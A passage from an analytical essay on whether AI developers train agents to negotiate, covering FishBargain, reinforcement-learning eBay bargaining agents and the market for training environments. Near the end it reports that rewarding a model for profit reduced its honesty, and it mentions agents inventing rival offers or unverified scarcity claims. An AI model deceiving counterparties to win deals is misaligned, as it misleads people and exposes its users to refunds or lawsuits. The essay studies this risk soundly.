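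These savings are weak evidence of how well the agent bargains. Many of the contracts would otherwise not have been negotiated, so even a mediocre negotiator could save money. Suppose a company has 2,000 small contracts worth $50,000 a year each, and an agent saves it 3%, or $3 million a year. If training the agent to bargain better then raises the saving to 3.3%, the company gains another $300,000 a year, a tenth of what it already saved by having an agent ask every supplier for better terms.

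Pactum's description of its method could fit a system of fixed rules, a scaffold around a general model, or a model trained with reinforcement learning. The company's commercial success is therefore evidence that companies will pay for automated negotiation, but not that they are paying for training specific to bargaining.

### FishBargain's scaffold

*FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a bargaining agent they built for Xianyu, Alibaba's online flea market. It is for people who sell second-hand goods and often lose a sale because they are away when a buyer writes or don't know how to haggle. Thousands of sellers have tested it.

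FishBargain is a scaffold around a language model, with three parts. The first works out what price the buyer is offering, even when the offer is indirect, such as "How about a 20% discount?" The second, a planner, chooses an action, such as making a counter-offer or refusing, after considering how the buyer might respond. It also picks a style of persuasion at random from a list including humour, free shipping and comparisons with other products. If the action calls for a price, a simple program draws one at random from a range based on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest price. The third part writes a message from the action, the style and any price.

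The table shows what happened when Kong and colleagues added each part to a basic agent. The final column gives the selling price on a scale from the seller's minimum (0%) to the list price (100%).

| Version | Successful negotiations | Price between minimum and list |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 55.3% | 4.8% |
| With price tracking | 68.2% | 14.9% |
| With planned actions | 56.1% | 11.3% |
| With persuasion styles | 59.6% | 9.6% |
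| With anticipation of the buyer | 60.8% | 11.7% |
| With everything | 69.3% | 15.4% |

Price tracking alone produced nearly all of the improvement. The model apparently struggled most with keeping track of the numbers, and newer models may not need this help.

The complete agent was still a weak haggler. If a seller listed a camera for $100 and would accept $80, the agent's score of 15.4% means selling it for about $83, compared with $81 for the basic agent. (Kong and colleagues describe a higher score as better for the buyer, but by their formula it is better for the seller.) GPT-4o judged when a deal had taken place and at what price, and the paper doesn't explain who played the buyers, so results in live sales may differ.

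Alibaba's FishBargain team collected 11,130 bargaining conversations between buyers and sellers on Xianyu and had a model summarise the persuasion styles in conversations of this kind, but the team describes no reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues class FishBargain among the systems that leave a model's weights unchanged, and argue that the underlying model's strategic ability limits what such systems can achieve.

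A scaffold may have been the sensible choice for a marketplace. Alibaba's users are on both sides of every sale, so if its agent wins an extra $5 for the seller, another customer pays $5 more. The marketplace benefits more clearly when the agent completes a sale that would otherwise have failed.

### Learning to haggle on eBay

Researchers had already shown that reinforcement learning could be useful for bargaining on a real marketplace. In *The Science of the Deal* (2022), Etan Green and Barry Plunkett trained agents to bargain over eBay's "Best Offer" listings, where a buyer can propose less than the list price and each side can make up to three offers. The agents chose prices but wrote no messages.

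Reinforcement learning requires far more practice than an agent could get on eBay, so Green and Plunkett trained a neural network on records of past negotiations to predict when buyers would arrive, what they would offer and how sellers would respond. This let their agent bargain against millions of simulated people in a couple of days.

As a buyer, the agent opened lower than people do, bargained for longer, and bought more items at lower prices. As a seller, it also sold more items at higher prices, mainly by refusing most first offers, especially generous ones. Someone who immediately offers $55 for a bicycle listed at $60 can probably afford $60. Many sellers would gladly accept the $55, but if the seller refuses, human buyers often conclude that the price is firm and pay it in full.

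Green and Plunkett (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, call the lack of reliable practice environments the fundamental obstacle to using the method in the real world. Their own simulator learned from eBay data that recorded whether an offer came with a message but not what the message said, so it couldn't learn the effect of a polite or rude one. The data also didn't include absurd offers such as $0, which an agent might try during training, so Green and Plunkett allowed only offers that were common in the data.

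Language models have partly removed this obstacle. A model playing the seller can respond to a rude message and reject an offer of $0, as the seller did with Liu and colleagues' buyer. Researchers can now build bargaining environments easily, and *Learning to Sell* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to agents that sell several products. But a simulated seller may not react as a person would, whereas Green and Plunkett based theirs on real people's behaviour.

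### What developers buy

Since 2025, developers have spent heavily on training environments. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending on environments for coding and computer use at tens of millions of dollars a year. These figures could both be right, since the first is a plan and the second covers only some vendors. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 companies selling environments. It reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of imitation websites at about $20,000 each, or at least several million dollars in total.

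Investors expect the market to keep growing. Bespoke Labs, which makes training environments for AI agents, raised $40 million from Wing VC and others (Dina, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, July 2026). Plato, which simulates whole jobs for agents to learn, raised $16 million (Stanciuc, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, October 2026).

Most known demand for training tasks is for work other than bargaining. Mathematics and coding came first, and Barber and Denain's interviewees expected the fastest growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports, editing spreadsheets and updating customer records. One founder said labs look for tasks that are valuable and "quantifiable". A negotiated price is easy to quantify, so if labs aren't buying many negotiation tasks, the likelier reason is that they don't yet consider the skill valuable enough.

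Some environments come close to deal-making. Halluminate sells simulations of financial work, and its chief executive told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that four of the top five American labs with closed models were customers. The company also tests models on 88 tasks that involve checking a business before an acquisition. In one, the agent has to revise a contract as the deal's terms change, using 160 files and 21 emails. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51% across the tasks. An agent trained on similar work would learn to record what the parties agreed, but not necessarily to negotiate a better deal.

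At least one vendor offers bargaining practice for AI agents. Centific's *Marketplace · Agent-to-Agent Negotiation* has 20 scenarios and puts an agent in a market with nine opponents, where it haggles over prices, checks reputations, makes payments and barters. The scoring covers seven aspects of behaviour, including whether the agent reveals its budget or gives in as soon as someone pushes back. It doesn't rely on the number of deals the agent makes.

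Centific's tests found problems that a reward based only on price would miss. In 7 of 65 recorded settlements, the agent paid an account that resembled the seller's or handed over goods before the money arrived. When a stronger model took more of the value, both sides still rated the deals as almost equally fair, as people did in Project Deal. Centific doesn't name any buyers for this environment, so its existence is only weak evidence that large developers train models to bargain.

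These figures don't show whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI rewards its models for the outcomes of deals. Barber and Denain say the market is largely hidden from outsiders. They cite job postings at Anthropic and xAI as signs that developers also build their own environments, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Even a vendor may not know whether a customer uses its product for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for a model to imitate.

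### Reasons to hold back

A developer whose model serves both buyers and sellers faces a larger version of Alibaba's problem. Suppose training raises an agent's share by 0.10 whether it is buying or selling. When both sides use the trained model, the gains cancel out, and tougher bargaining may cause more talks to fail. The training then benefits customers only when the other side uses another company's agent or no agent at all. Competition could still push developers to train for bargaining, as Dafoe argues of new technology in general.

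Training an agent for profit also risks making it dishonest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded a small model for profit, its honesty score fell along with its opponents' share of the surplus. A customer who bought something because an agent invented a rival offer might demand the money back or sue. Scaffolds can also cause this problem. In one of its persuasion styles, FishBargain warns that the item may soon sell out, and Kong and colleagues describe no check that the warning is true.

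Developers can also get part of the gain without training. Wang and colleagues told each agent in their simulated market that it was "not a courtesy chatbot" and should get its user the largest legitimate surplus. They advised it to hide its price limit, offer less than it could pay and walk away from weak deals, but never to put profit above honesty. A company could write such a prompt in an afternoon. The *G* in the formula should therefore be the gain over a well-instructed agent, which may be much smaller than the gain over an agent told only to buy something.

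The eBay study also supports this point, because Green and Plunkett found that simple tactics were enough to get most of their agent's gains. Once training an agent with reinforcement learning has revealed that a seller should refuse a generous first offer, anyone can put that advice in a prompt.

Waiting for better general models is another cheap option. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-5.5 won 0.08 more of the surplus than GPT-5.4, close to the 0.10 gain assumed in the worked example. A company that trained its own agent on the older model would have lost most of its advantage once others switched to the newer one. It could repeat the training on each new model, though, and would only have to pay for new tasks if the old ones became too easy.

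Developers may also train models to bargain without intending to. In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a simulated customer support department and found that its new abilities carried over to tasks outside the simulation. If this extends to negotiation, training on ordinary office work will make agents better at bargaining, as the by-product view predicts. Erdil and colleagues expect later training tasks to include running mock online shops. Rewarding a model for such a shop's profit would train it specifically to bargain, even if the developer only wanted it to get better at long tasks.
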